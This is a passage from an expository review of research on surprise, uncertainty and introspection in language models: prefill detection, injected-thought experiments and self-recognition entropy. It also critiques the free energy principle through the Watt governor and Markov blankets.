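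Bogdan used simulations to test ways of measuring this kind of uncertainty. The simulated agents were toy models, not language models, and Bogdan knew their true uncertainty. The more uncertain agents gave more varied answers when Bogdan reworded a task (a rank correlation of 1.00 with true uncertainty) or sampled repeatedly (0.96). The gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04.

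A pilot with a real model, Mistral 7B, was less successful. It used a measure based on how much the model's answers varied and how often it chose "cannot be determined". This measure averaged 0.37 for questions meant to be uncertain and 0.40 for questions with definite answers. The model consistently responded that one uncertain question had no settled answer, so its responses didn't vary. But it multiplied 47 by 83 correctly only once in 15 attempts, and its wrong answers varied.

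The main experiment tested seven real models on 45 questions, using five prompts that specified either a direct answer or reasoning of various lengths. Each combination was run five times, for a total of 7,875 responses. Thirty-one questions were chosen for their uncertainty, and a response to one of these counted as correct only if its answer was "cannot be determined". The other 14 questions, on arithmetic and probability, had definite answers. Bogdan had registered the prediction in advance.

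Models chose "cannot be determined" in 77.1 percent of direct responses, 66.5 percent when asked for up to three steps and 62.1 percent when asked to reason without a limit. Accuracy on the definite questions fell by only 1.7 points on average. After adjusting for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimated a drop of 17.3 points on the uncertain questions (95 percent interval, 7.7 to 25.5).

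The effect was strong in three Qwen models, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reversed in Phi-3.5. The probability that the effect had the predicted direction fell to 0.935, below the 0.95 threshold for the study's main analysis, when Bogdan allowed the effect of length to vary by question. None of the seven models was specially trained to reason at length.

This is good evidence that asking for reasoning changed some models' answers, but weaker evidence for the theory. Bogdan didn't calculate free energy in any of the models or measure their uncertainty about their own precision. Models also abstained less, which isn't always a mistake. One of the benchmark's sample questions asks whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035, and a forecaster could reasonably answer "no".

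A useful control would be answerable questions of the same form that still include "cannot be determined" as an option. If reasoning simply made models less willing to choose that option, their accuracy on these questions would rise.

The same data also show why observed length is a poor guide. When Bogdan counted the sentences the models wrote, longer reasoning was associated with *more* correct responses on uncertain questions, relative to definite ones. The association reversed when Bogdan counted paragraphs instead, or used only the variation in length caused by the assigned prompts.

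### One signal with several causes

A signal can predict wrong answers accurately even if it has many possible causes. One of the simplest causes, discussed in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026), is that a model may divide its probability among different spellings of the same answer. If three spellings of "Paris" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats, the same as if those probabilities were split among three different cities.

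Katz avoids open-ended answers by having models rate statements on a fixed scale and comparing the surprisal of each number. The method then rescales the probabilities of the listed numbers to add up to 1, which makes ratings easier to compare but can hide doubt about the question itself. For example, if two listed answers have raw probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, they become 0.9 and 0.1, so the model appears confident even though it assigned 99 percent of its probability to outputs that weren't listed.

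In Katz's tests, ambiguous statements tended to have higher entropy. But an ambiguous statement can make a reasonable answer look wrong. Given only "The virus was detected", two 14-billion-parameter models rated the virus as more ecological than technological, although Katz meant a computer virus. When a longer sentence mentioned corrupted files and email attachments, both models gave it the highest technological rating.

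Researchers can separate the possible causes by changing one of them at a time.

| Possible cause | Example | A control that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare wording | An unusual idiom in an easy question | Reword the question without changing its meaning, and combine different spellings of an answer |
| Several valid answers | "Name a prime number below 20" | Group answers by meaning and have people mark every acceptable one |
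| A hard question | 47 × 83 | Supply an intermediate result, and compare questions of equal difficulty |
| A false belief | The model expects "Sydney" as Australia's capital and reads "Canberra" | Supply a reliable source and check whether the surprisal and the answer both change |

The controls also need answers of similar length, because a reworded question or an added source may lead the model to write more. Questions about events known to be random, such as dice rolls, would help separate noise from ignorance, as with the coins. A signal that rises as much for a fair die as for a misunderstood fact can't identify the misunderstanding.

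None of these signals detects a confident mistake. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 and writes it, the surprisal is only 0.02 nats. "Canberra", at a probability of 0.01, would have a surprisal of 4.6 nats, but an observer would have to know the correct answer to run that test. Repeated sampling wouldn't help much either, since the model would write "Sydney" about 98 times in 100.

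## How a language model reacts to surprise in its own text

An observer can calculate a language model's surprisal, but that doesn't show whether the model registers surprise or uses it. This matters most for text the model wrote, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Active inference also describes agents whose output shapes their own input, but researchers disagree about whether language models are active inference agents.

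### The missing loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, call language models atypical active inference agents. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, which lowers that text's average surprisal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to perception and count the model's output as action, because people carry out plans it writes, other programs use its output, and some of its text ends up on web pages that later models learn from.

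In their view, the models of 2023 lacked a fast connection from action back to perception. For de Vries, the defining property of a physical AI agent is a closed loop in which its actions change the world and its sensors pick up the change. Animals are in such a loop all the time. But developers trained a new language model only about once a year, and most of the effects of what the previous model had written never reached the training data.

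Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter loop between a model's actions and what it observes would make the model more aware of itself. They expect models to learn about themselves by observing the effects of what they do, much as someone who could see only the pictures from dozens of security cameras could find themselves by waving a hand. They also predicted that such models would start to change the world to fit their predictions.

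Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues (2024) see a deeper difference between living things and language models. According to Kulveit and colleagues' summary of their argument, living things learn their models of the world by acting with a purpose and predicting the results, so their knowledge rests on experience that matters to them. Language models learn from text instead. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) extend the point to robots. Engineers often start with a language model and attach vision and movement to it, whereas a child handles cups long before learning the word "fragile". The researchers concede that nobody yet knows whether mostly passive training will reach a limit. Passive and active learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

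The loop between action and perception has partly closed for language models since 2023. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that act in the world as well as write about it. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message perceives the result of its action within seconds, even if its weights don't change. To be an active inference agent, it would also have to choose its actions to fulfil its predictions. But developers usually train assistants to give answers that people prefer or that pass a test, and such answers need not make the model's future input more predictable.

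A language model's smallest feedback loop runs from one token to the next, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. Kulveit and colleagues noted that this input doesn't mark which text the model wrote and which came from someone else, and they compared this to a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, animals tell the two apart because the brain sends a copy of each motor command to its sensory systems, which then cancel or weaken the expected effects. If a language model had learned something comparable, it would process its own text differently from text written by others.

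### Less uncertainty about its own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models are less uncertain about the next token in their own replies than in web text. They measured this uncertainty as output entropy. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, roughly equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens. The median on its own chat replies was 0.02 nats, roughly equivalent to giving one token a probability of 99.7 percent and another 0.3 percent.

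That comparison is between chat replies and web pages, which differ in format, style and purpose as well as author. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy on all the answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, and this was also true when all five answered as a pirate and when they answered as a scientist. If Llama's answers had simply been the easiest to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's.

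Authorship mattered much less than the medians suggest. Among models with around 70 billion parameters, the gap between a model's own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, compared with 1.72 nats between the chat replies and the web pages. So most of that larger difference probably came from the format and the kind of text. The authorship gap was smaller in smaller models and essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters.

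The developers of one model, OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters, had released versions from successive stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared each version's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' text, presented either as the assistant's reply or in another format.

| Stage completed | Own text as the assistant's reply | Own text in other formats |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No clear difference | No clear difference |
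| Learning from example replies | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| Learning from better and worse replies | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, the only one of these stages in which the model learns from its current output. The two earlier stages use replies prepared in advance, so a model can acquire at least this form of self-recognition without the tighter feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues had in mind.

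A model may also have lower entropy on its own text without recognizing that it wrote it. Its own text consists mostly of tokens it considered likely, so if reading likely tokens makes the model more certain, its entropy would be lower there even if it represented nothing about the author. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training could start a cascade in which greater confidence in the assistant's replies leads to fewer surprising tokens, which increases confidence further.

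### What one surprising token does

To test whether surprise affects uncertainty, they fixed a text, recorded the model's entropy H, and added a single token chosen from the model's own predictions. The token's surprisal is S. They then measured how far the entropy of the next prediction had moved, ΔH, and repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

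ΔH/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + β

S − H is positive when a token is more surprising than the model expected on average. The number a sets how strongly the model's uncertainty responds to this excess, and β is the change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that H is 0.90 nats. Let a be 0.2, and let β be 0 for web text and −0.3 for chat. (These values are only for illustration.)

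| Token added | Surprisal S | (S − H)/H | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.43 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Probability 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Probability 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.56 | 1.18 | 0.91 |

On web text, a likely token makes the model more certain about what comes next, and less likely tokens make it less certain. These changes average out to zero if the model samples tokens from its own probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, its entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) falls step after step. Asvin G. and Lindsey observed this pattern in the base model, the version before post-training. Its entropy stayed about level when they sampled at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures, which favour likely tokens, and rose at a high temperature.

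The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in chat. β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in chat, so the post-trained model became more certain in chat even after a token with no excess surprise.

This β can't apply throughout a reply, because at −0.3 per token, average entropy would fall by 97 percent in ten tokens. All the chat measurements came from the beginning of a reply, where many openings are possible and the first word determines much of what follows. The web measurements came from running text. Part of the negative β may therefore reflect the position in the text rather than the chat format, and measurements from the middle of replies would help separate the two.

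### Readable signals and causal signals

The rule describes the model's inputs and outputs, but not what happens in between. To find an internal surprise signal, Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded the activity in one of Llama's 80 layers, grouped the recordings by the surprisal of the token just read, and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so an observer could estimate the surprisal from the internal activity alone. Grouping by the entropy of the model's next prediction produced a similar curve.

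A readable signal may play no part in the result, as with the logged surprisals in the medical test, so the researchers tried changing it. They "steered" the model by pushing its internal activity towards one of the averages while it ran. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy and steering towards low surprise reduced it, by roughly as much as the surprisal values differed.

When the researchers steered the model along the entropy curve, aiming at values from 0 to 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. It should have moved by about 0.93 if the curve had controlled the model's uncertainty. An engineer could use this signal to measure the model's uncertainty accurately, but changing the signal wouldn't change how certain the model is.

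The two results are only partly comparable because the interventions differed in strength and in the number of layers. For surprise, the researchers moved the activity halfway to each average in the first 40 layers. For entropy, they moved it one and a half times the full distance, but in only 17 layers. The entropy result also concerns only one curve, and the model could represent its uncertainty in some other form that does affect its output.

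A gauge of this kind might also give wrong readings on the model's own text if it was calibrated on text written by others. In conversations with the same format, the curves for Llama's own replies ran in almost entirely different directions from the curves for replies written by another model.

### Asking the model whether it began its own reply

In prefilling, developers write the first few words of a model's reply and let the model continue. If the model registers surprise at words it wouldn't have chosen, it might use that surprise to tell that someone else wrote them.

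Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this with eight pairs of questions. One question in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. The post-trained Llama chose much the same topics each time it answered an open question, while the base model's choices varied more. In all eight pairs, when the researchers began the answer to the open question with words like "Haggis is", the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed the question that named the topic. In the base model the effect was reversed, possibly because the added words narrowed a very open choice.

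The researchers then told the post-trained model that there was a 50 percent chance of a prefilled opening, and asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer and give a verdict. To find out what the verdict depended on, they replaced the keys and values the model had stored for one question with those from the other question in the pair. An attention layer stores a key for each token, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The swap was possible because the two questions had the same number of tokens.

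They made this exchange in both directions:

- **Hiding a real prefill.** The model received the open question about food and a prefilled opening about haggis. The researchers replaced the stored question with the one about haggis. They ran this test on the five topics where the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the exchange, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements.
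- **Creating a false alarm.** The model answered the open question freely and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers put in the stored question about haggis, the model reported a prefill that had never happened. They could produce this error for all eight topics, although the timing of the exchange mattered for some of them.

The exchange worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just as the analysis began. By then, any surprise the model registered while writing the answer had already occurred. The verdict still changed from "prefilled" to "not prefilled" for an answer whose opening the model hadn't written, and from "not prefilled" to "prefilled" for an answer it had written freely, so that surprise can't have determined the verdict by itself.

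The exchange might still have worked by changing a surprise signal during the analysis. To check, Asvin G. and Lindsey calculated each attention layer's output with the original question and again with the replacement. They then split the difference into a part along the surprise and entropy directions they had found and a part containing everything else. For example, if the exchange changes an output by (3, 4) and only the first number relates to surprise, the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4).

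When they added only the surprise and entropy part, the verdict was the same as with no exchange, but adding only the remainder produced the exchange's full effect. They give no figures for this test, and it covers only the directions they had identified. Still, together with the late exchange, it is good evidence that the verdict doesn't rely on the surprise signal that changes the model's entropy.

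Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored while it was reading the question. The exchange alone doesn't quite establish this, because the stored vectors also contain the question. After the exchange, the model might be checking whether an answer about pizza fits a question about haggis. The results before the exchange favour their interpretation, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and the model still flagged it. A stricter test would keep the question the same and change only the food the model was planning to name.

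A language model can have an internal surprise signal that affects its predictions but not use that signal when it reports on its own text. Asking the model whether its text surprised it is therefore an unreliable way to read the signal. The reasons the model gives may also be unreliable. In one sample transcript, the model correctly detected a prefill in an answer about a colour and explained that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. The exchange experiments suggest that verdicts like this depend on a comparison with the stored question or intention, which the model left out of its explanation.

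Earlier research had suggested that a model's explicit claims to have written a text and its implicit preference for its own text depend on separate mechanisms. Ackerman and Panickssery found in 2025 that a smaller Llama chat model could tell its own writing from that of humans, while its base model could not. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that the predictability of a text to that chat model was only weakly related to whether the model would claim to have written it. Other researchers had found that models used as judges prefer their own text largely because it is predictable to them. Both findings can be true if the mechanisms are separate.

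Newer models show a similar split. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 32 to 40 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 either flagged a prefill but went along with it, or returned to its usual answer without flagging anything. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the prefill, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they abandoned it.

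The internal evidence is narrower. Several of the main experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All the models Asvin G. and Lindsey tested were well behind the best ones available, and the questions were short and simple. An agent constantly alternates between its own text and tool results, files and web pages, and nobody knows how the signals behave when the author changes every few lines. The researchers also don't know how the surprise signal changes the model's entropy.

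### Can a model report its internal states at all?

In other experiments, researchers add a vector associated with a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises results in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of its usable responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time. The model apparently detected something unusual without identifying it, then guessed a common word. An out-of-place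 word in the text wasn't enough to trigger a report, since neither model reported an injection when the researchers prefilled a word such as "Bread" and injected nothing.

Even a correct "yes" may not show that the model detected an injected thought. At one setting, Qwen also answered "yes" 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that detection is real at the layers where its rate clearly exceeded the rate of such answers.

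Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could reliably detect real injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeds a threshold, without representing anything about the model's own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey's own account of the injection experiments, likewise considers anomaly detection a possible mechanism and suggests that several narrow circuits may each support a different kind of report.

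Other results are more favourable to introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, although success on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model learned to make certain decisions and, much later in training, began to describe them accurately without being trained to describe itself. The study found evidence that the decisions and the accurate descriptions shared an internal cause. Llama's surprise signal and its verdict on prefills lacked this connection.

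One criterion in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is that a report counts as introspective only if changing the internal property it describes would change the report. Ordinary training on correct answers doesn't guarantee this. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active a single internal unit was when the model read a given word. The reports closely matched the unit's natural activity. But when they set the unit to a different value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for units in later layers. The models had learned to infer the value from something that normally accompanied it, which Tang and colleagues call "causal bypass".

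Researchers changed a unit's value at random during training and required the model to report the new value. After this training, the model's reports followed most of the changes and were also more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text. The skill didn't extend to units the model hadn't practised on.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report several quantities about themselves, including the entropy of their predictions at a particular word. The models learned to report most of these with little loss in their other abilities, and the reports generally stayed accurate when training changed the quantities they described. Some of the models send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and could report which one ranked highest. When Geiping changed that choice artificially, the reports stayed above chance in most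 tests, but not when a randomly chosen subnetwork replaced the top one. Even if a model reports its entropy correctly on ordinary text, it would need to pass the same kind of test before anyone could treat its reports as readings of the entropy itself.

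## A steam-engine governor described as active inference

Llama's internal activity contains a signal that follows surprise, even if the model's reports don't rely on it. An observer can also calculate a prediction error for a machine that contains no such signal, and the simplest version takes one line of mathematics. Suppose a quantity x decays towards a fixed value a:

dx/dt = −k(x − a)

The temperature x of a warm stone in a room at temperature a roughly follows the equation dx/dt = −k(x − a). The right-hand side is minus the slope of ½k(x − a)², so x always moves downhill on that curve. If the stone starts at 60 °C, the room is at 20 °C and k is 0.05 per minute, the stone reaches 40 °C after about 14 minutes, and ½k(x − a)² falls from 40 to 10.

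The distance-sensing robot's free energy had the same form, a squared error multiplied by a precision. An observer may therefore treat x − a as a prediction error and say that the stone minimises it, although nothing in the stone predicts anything. The equation doesn't determine what the prediction would be. The observer could say that the stone expects to be at 20 °C and acts to make that true, or that its temperature is an estimate of the room's temperature that it is still revising. The equation doesn't determine the precision either, since a precision of 1 with a step size of 0.05 gives the same cooling as a precision of 0.05 with a step size of 1.

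In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) described the Watt governor, a mechanical speed regulator for steam engines, as active inference. They chose it because the philosopher Tim van Gelder had used it to argue against the view that minds are computers. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains that a computer doing the governor's job would start by measuring the flywheel's speed, whereas the governor has no symbols that stand for anything.

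### How the governor works

The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle through gears. Two metal balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls sink and the valve reopens. Two equations describe the motion:

d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

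I dω/dt = K cos ψ − G

Here ψ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω the flywheel's speed, n the gear ratio, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms, b the friction and m the mass of a ball. In the first equation, spinning throws the balls outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction slows them. In the second, the steam drives the flywheel with a torque of K cos ψ and the load resists with a torque of G. The flywheel's moment of inertia, I, is its resistance to changes in speed.

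The machine is in balance when cos ψ₀ = G/K and (nω₀)² = g/(l cos ψ₀). If the arms are half a metre long and the load G is half of K, the arms rest at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about 60 times a minute. If the load rises to 0.6 of K, the arms rest at 53 degrees and the spindle turns about 55 times a minute, so the governor doesn't hold the engine to a single speed.

For small departures from balance, written Δψ and Δω, the equations become linear:

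d²Δψ/dt² = −(g sin²ψ₀ / (l cos ψ₀)) Δψ − (b/m) dΔψ/dt + (2g sin ψ₀ / (lω₀)) Δω

dΔω/dt = −(K/I) sin ψ₀ Δψ

The flywheel's equation looks like the stone's, except that the flywheel's speed changes in response to a departure in the arms' angle.

### The same equation from free energy

Baltieri and colleagues treat the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its arms and acts on the engine. They give it this generative model:

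ψ = x + z

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

The observed angle is a hidden state x plus noise z. The model expects x to return to ψ₀ at a rate α, apart from random disturbances w. If π_z and π_w are the precisions of z and w, and μ is the agent's best guess at a steady x, the free energy is

F = ½ [ π_z (ψ − μ)² + π_w α² (μ − ψ₀)² ] + constant

These are a sensory error and a prior error, as in the distance sensor. The guess μ settles where they balance. With equal precisions, it lies halfway between ψ and ψ₀ if α is 1, and 99 percent of the way to ψ₀ if α is 10. Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is so large that μ equals ψ₀, which removes μ from the equations. The standard robot controller reached the same extreme when its goal far outweighed its sensor reading.

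The agent can then lower F only through its action, a, which changes the observed angle. With a step size of κ, gradient descent gives

da/dt = −κ (∂ψ/∂a) π_z (ψ − ψ₀)

Finally, they set κ to 1, π_z to K/I and ∂ψ/∂a to sin ψ₀. The right-hand side becomes −(K/I) sin ψ₀ Δψ, so the equation matches the flywheel's, with the action in place of the flywheel's speed.

They chose these constants to make the equations match, and other choices would also work. In the 60-degree example, if the flywheel and spindle turn at the same speed, the arms' resting angle actually rises by 0.18 radians for each extra radian per second, while sin ψ₀ is 0.87. An observer who used the real slope of 0.18 could recover the same equation by making the governor's "sensory precision" 4.7 times higher, without changing the machine.

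The derivation also leaves out the motion of the balls, which still comes from ordinary mechanics. The linear equations imply that the arms settle only if b/m is greater than 2G/(Iω₀). With less friction, the arms swing wider and wider, and the ascribed prediction error grows. The free-energy equation does not predict this growth, because in it the angle responds to the action immediately, and such a system always settles.

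The governor also does not store the supposed prediction, ψ₀, which depends on the load. When the load rises from 0.5K to 0.6K, the prediction immediately drops from 60 to 53 degrees, creating an error of 7 degrees before the balls or the valve have moved.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The noise terms and α represent the observer's uncertainty and assumptions, and one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron to obey Coulomb's law. They still value active inference as a common mathematical language for control theory, psychology and biology.

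### The case for "as if"

Leading advocates of the free energy principle word their claim in a way that allows for much of this. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) write that anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state "can be construed as" performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. In such a state, a system's long-run statistics stay the same while something keeps driving it, as food drives an animal.

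The argument begins with a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Each state of the boundary corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. The average internal state can therefore represent that distribution, which an observer may read as a belief about the surroundings. On that reading, the system updates its belief as it tends towards lower surprisal.

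*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle almost tautological and compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. Physicists can use Hamilton's principle to simulate a ball's path, though it doesn't tell anyone how to throw the ball, and nobody supposes that the ball compares paths. On this view, finding that a governor minimises free energy doesn't count against the free energy principle. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) also reject the charge that users of the principle must be mistaking a model for the thing it models.

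The comparison with least action helps only if the systems of interest meet the principle's conditions, and that is where the technical dispute lies.

### Markov blankets

The boundary in Friston's argument is a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once their values are known:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

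A cell membrane is the usual example of a Markov blanket. If it is one, someone who knows the membrane's exact state can learn nothing more about the surroundings from the state of the cell's interior.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) objects to how the concept of a Markov blanket has changed. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, explains that the original "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, were tools for reasoning about a statistical model, while later work treats blankets as real boundaries between agents and the world. Independence in a model doesn't by itself establish such a boundary. The commentary *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) adds that an agent needs a causal representation of its own boundary to work out the effects of its actions, which it says makes the blanket depend on the observer.

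A physical barrier isn't always a Markov blanket either. Suppose three quantities, an inside, a boundary and an outside, each drift back to zero at the same rate under equal random disturbances. The boundary also pushes the other two with a strength of 1, and they don't affect each other directly. The inside and outside then have a correlation of 0.33. Knowing the boundary's present value reduces this to 0.20, whereas a Markov blanket would reduce it to zero. The correlation remains because the boundary's past values still affect both sides and can't be fully inferred from its present value.

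Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that, in general, a barrier to direct influence doesn't imply statistical independence, nor does independence imply a barrier. They also give a counterexample to the original lemma that expressed a system's motion as descent on free energy, and conclude that the Bayesian reading isn't sufficiently justified. Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none defeats the principle, which applies only where both conditions hold, though they acknowledged that early versions hadn't made this explicit. In a 2021 revision, Biehl and colleagues argued that the amended equations still weren't general enough, and that one later set of assumptions would prevent the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones. They point out that their critique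 doesn't affect agents that engineers design to minimise free energy.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and weakly coupled. They found that the conditions hold only for a narrow range of parameters and require a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in living things. Even where the conditions hold, the principle describes average motion, which can differ greatly from what a system does at a particular time. In their analogy, a population might maximise its fitness on average, but knowing this would be little help in predicting what one animal does next.

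Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, reply that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal, free energy and their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts two of Aguilera and colleagues' derivations as largely correct but does not consider them fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel concedes that the usual version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version about whole paths, instead of momentary states, would restore the principle's explanatory power.

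Pearson (2026) tested a nonlinear case in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, using a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete and die, so they look like good candidates for having Markov blankets. Pearson measured how much the concentration inside a spot reveals about the concentration just outside it.

| What the observer also knows | Information shared by inside and outside (nats) |
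|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| The concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

A Markov blanket would have brought the figure close to zero. Knowing the flow raised it instead, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. For example, if heat flows through a wall in proportion to the temperature difference, someone who knows the flow and the temperature of the room can work out the temperature outside. If the room is at 20 degrees and the flow corresponds to a drop of 5 degrees, it is 15 degrees outside.

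Pearson used average concentrations, so a fuller description of the spots might still contain a blanket. A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the inside of the spot from everything beyond the band. Pearson attributes this to the short range of the chemistry, which would have the same effect in any such field, and doesn't count it as evidence of inference.

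### Does the description help?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, accepts that the principle is true by definition but argues that it does little to help us understand any particular mind. He doesn't object to the hypothesis that the human cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, since that could turn out to be false. But that hypothesis can't follow from a principle that covers both bacteria and human brains.

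Byrnes supports this with a quiz about what happens when an ordinary thermostat has a sticky spring, or when two thermostats control one heater. These questions are quick to answer using feedback control. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing further each way. If the two thermostats are set to 18 and 21 degrees, the room stays near 18 when the heater runs only if both call for heat, and near 21 when either one is enough. Describing the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature makes the questions harder. Similarly, the governor's friction condition came from the mechanics.

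Byrnes also distinguishes a thermostat from a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later. Using "prediction" for both hides this difference. A third objection is that people can want things they don't expect. The robot arm supports this objection, because its standard controller merged its goal with its belief and so misjudged the arm's position.

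A commenter on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* argues that Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of Newton's laws, is also nearly tautological and covers both atoms and stars. Byrnes answers that physicists keep encountering Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems, and asks for a plausible claim about the brain that the free energy principle makes similarly easy to see. Another commenter accepts that even a rock "learns" the temperature around it, but says that active inference makes substantive claims that the free energy principle doesn't.

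The neuroscientist Jeff Beck gives probably the best defence. Beck says the aim is to define "agent" and "belief" in physical terms, and a definition is supposed to be a tautology. Set theory seemed clear until mathematicians formalised it and found contradictions, and the everyday idea of a belief might have similar faults. Byrnes replies that someone who fully understands a robot's algorithm can already say what it will do and why, without defining belief. This reply is fair for a program whose code is open, but less helpful for a trained network whose algorithm nobody has worked out.

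### When a machine's states can count as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, took up part of Beck's problem. They consider a machine that moves from one internal state to another when it receives an input. An interpretation assigns each state y a belief q(h|y) about some hidden fact h, and adds a model p(s|h) of how that fact produces inputs. It is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′,

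q(h|y) p(s|h) = q(s|y) q(h|y′)

where q(s|y) is the probability of the input according to the belief and model. This is Bayes' rule, with the machine's next state in the role of the posterior. The test depends only on how the machine changes, not on its surroundings, so a machine can have consistent beliefs that are false.

This restricts which interpretations a machine can have. Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which all its states represent the same belief. But if a machine with finitely many states could jump from any state to any other after any input, it would have only that interpretation, because every state it could jump to would have to represent the one correct posterior.

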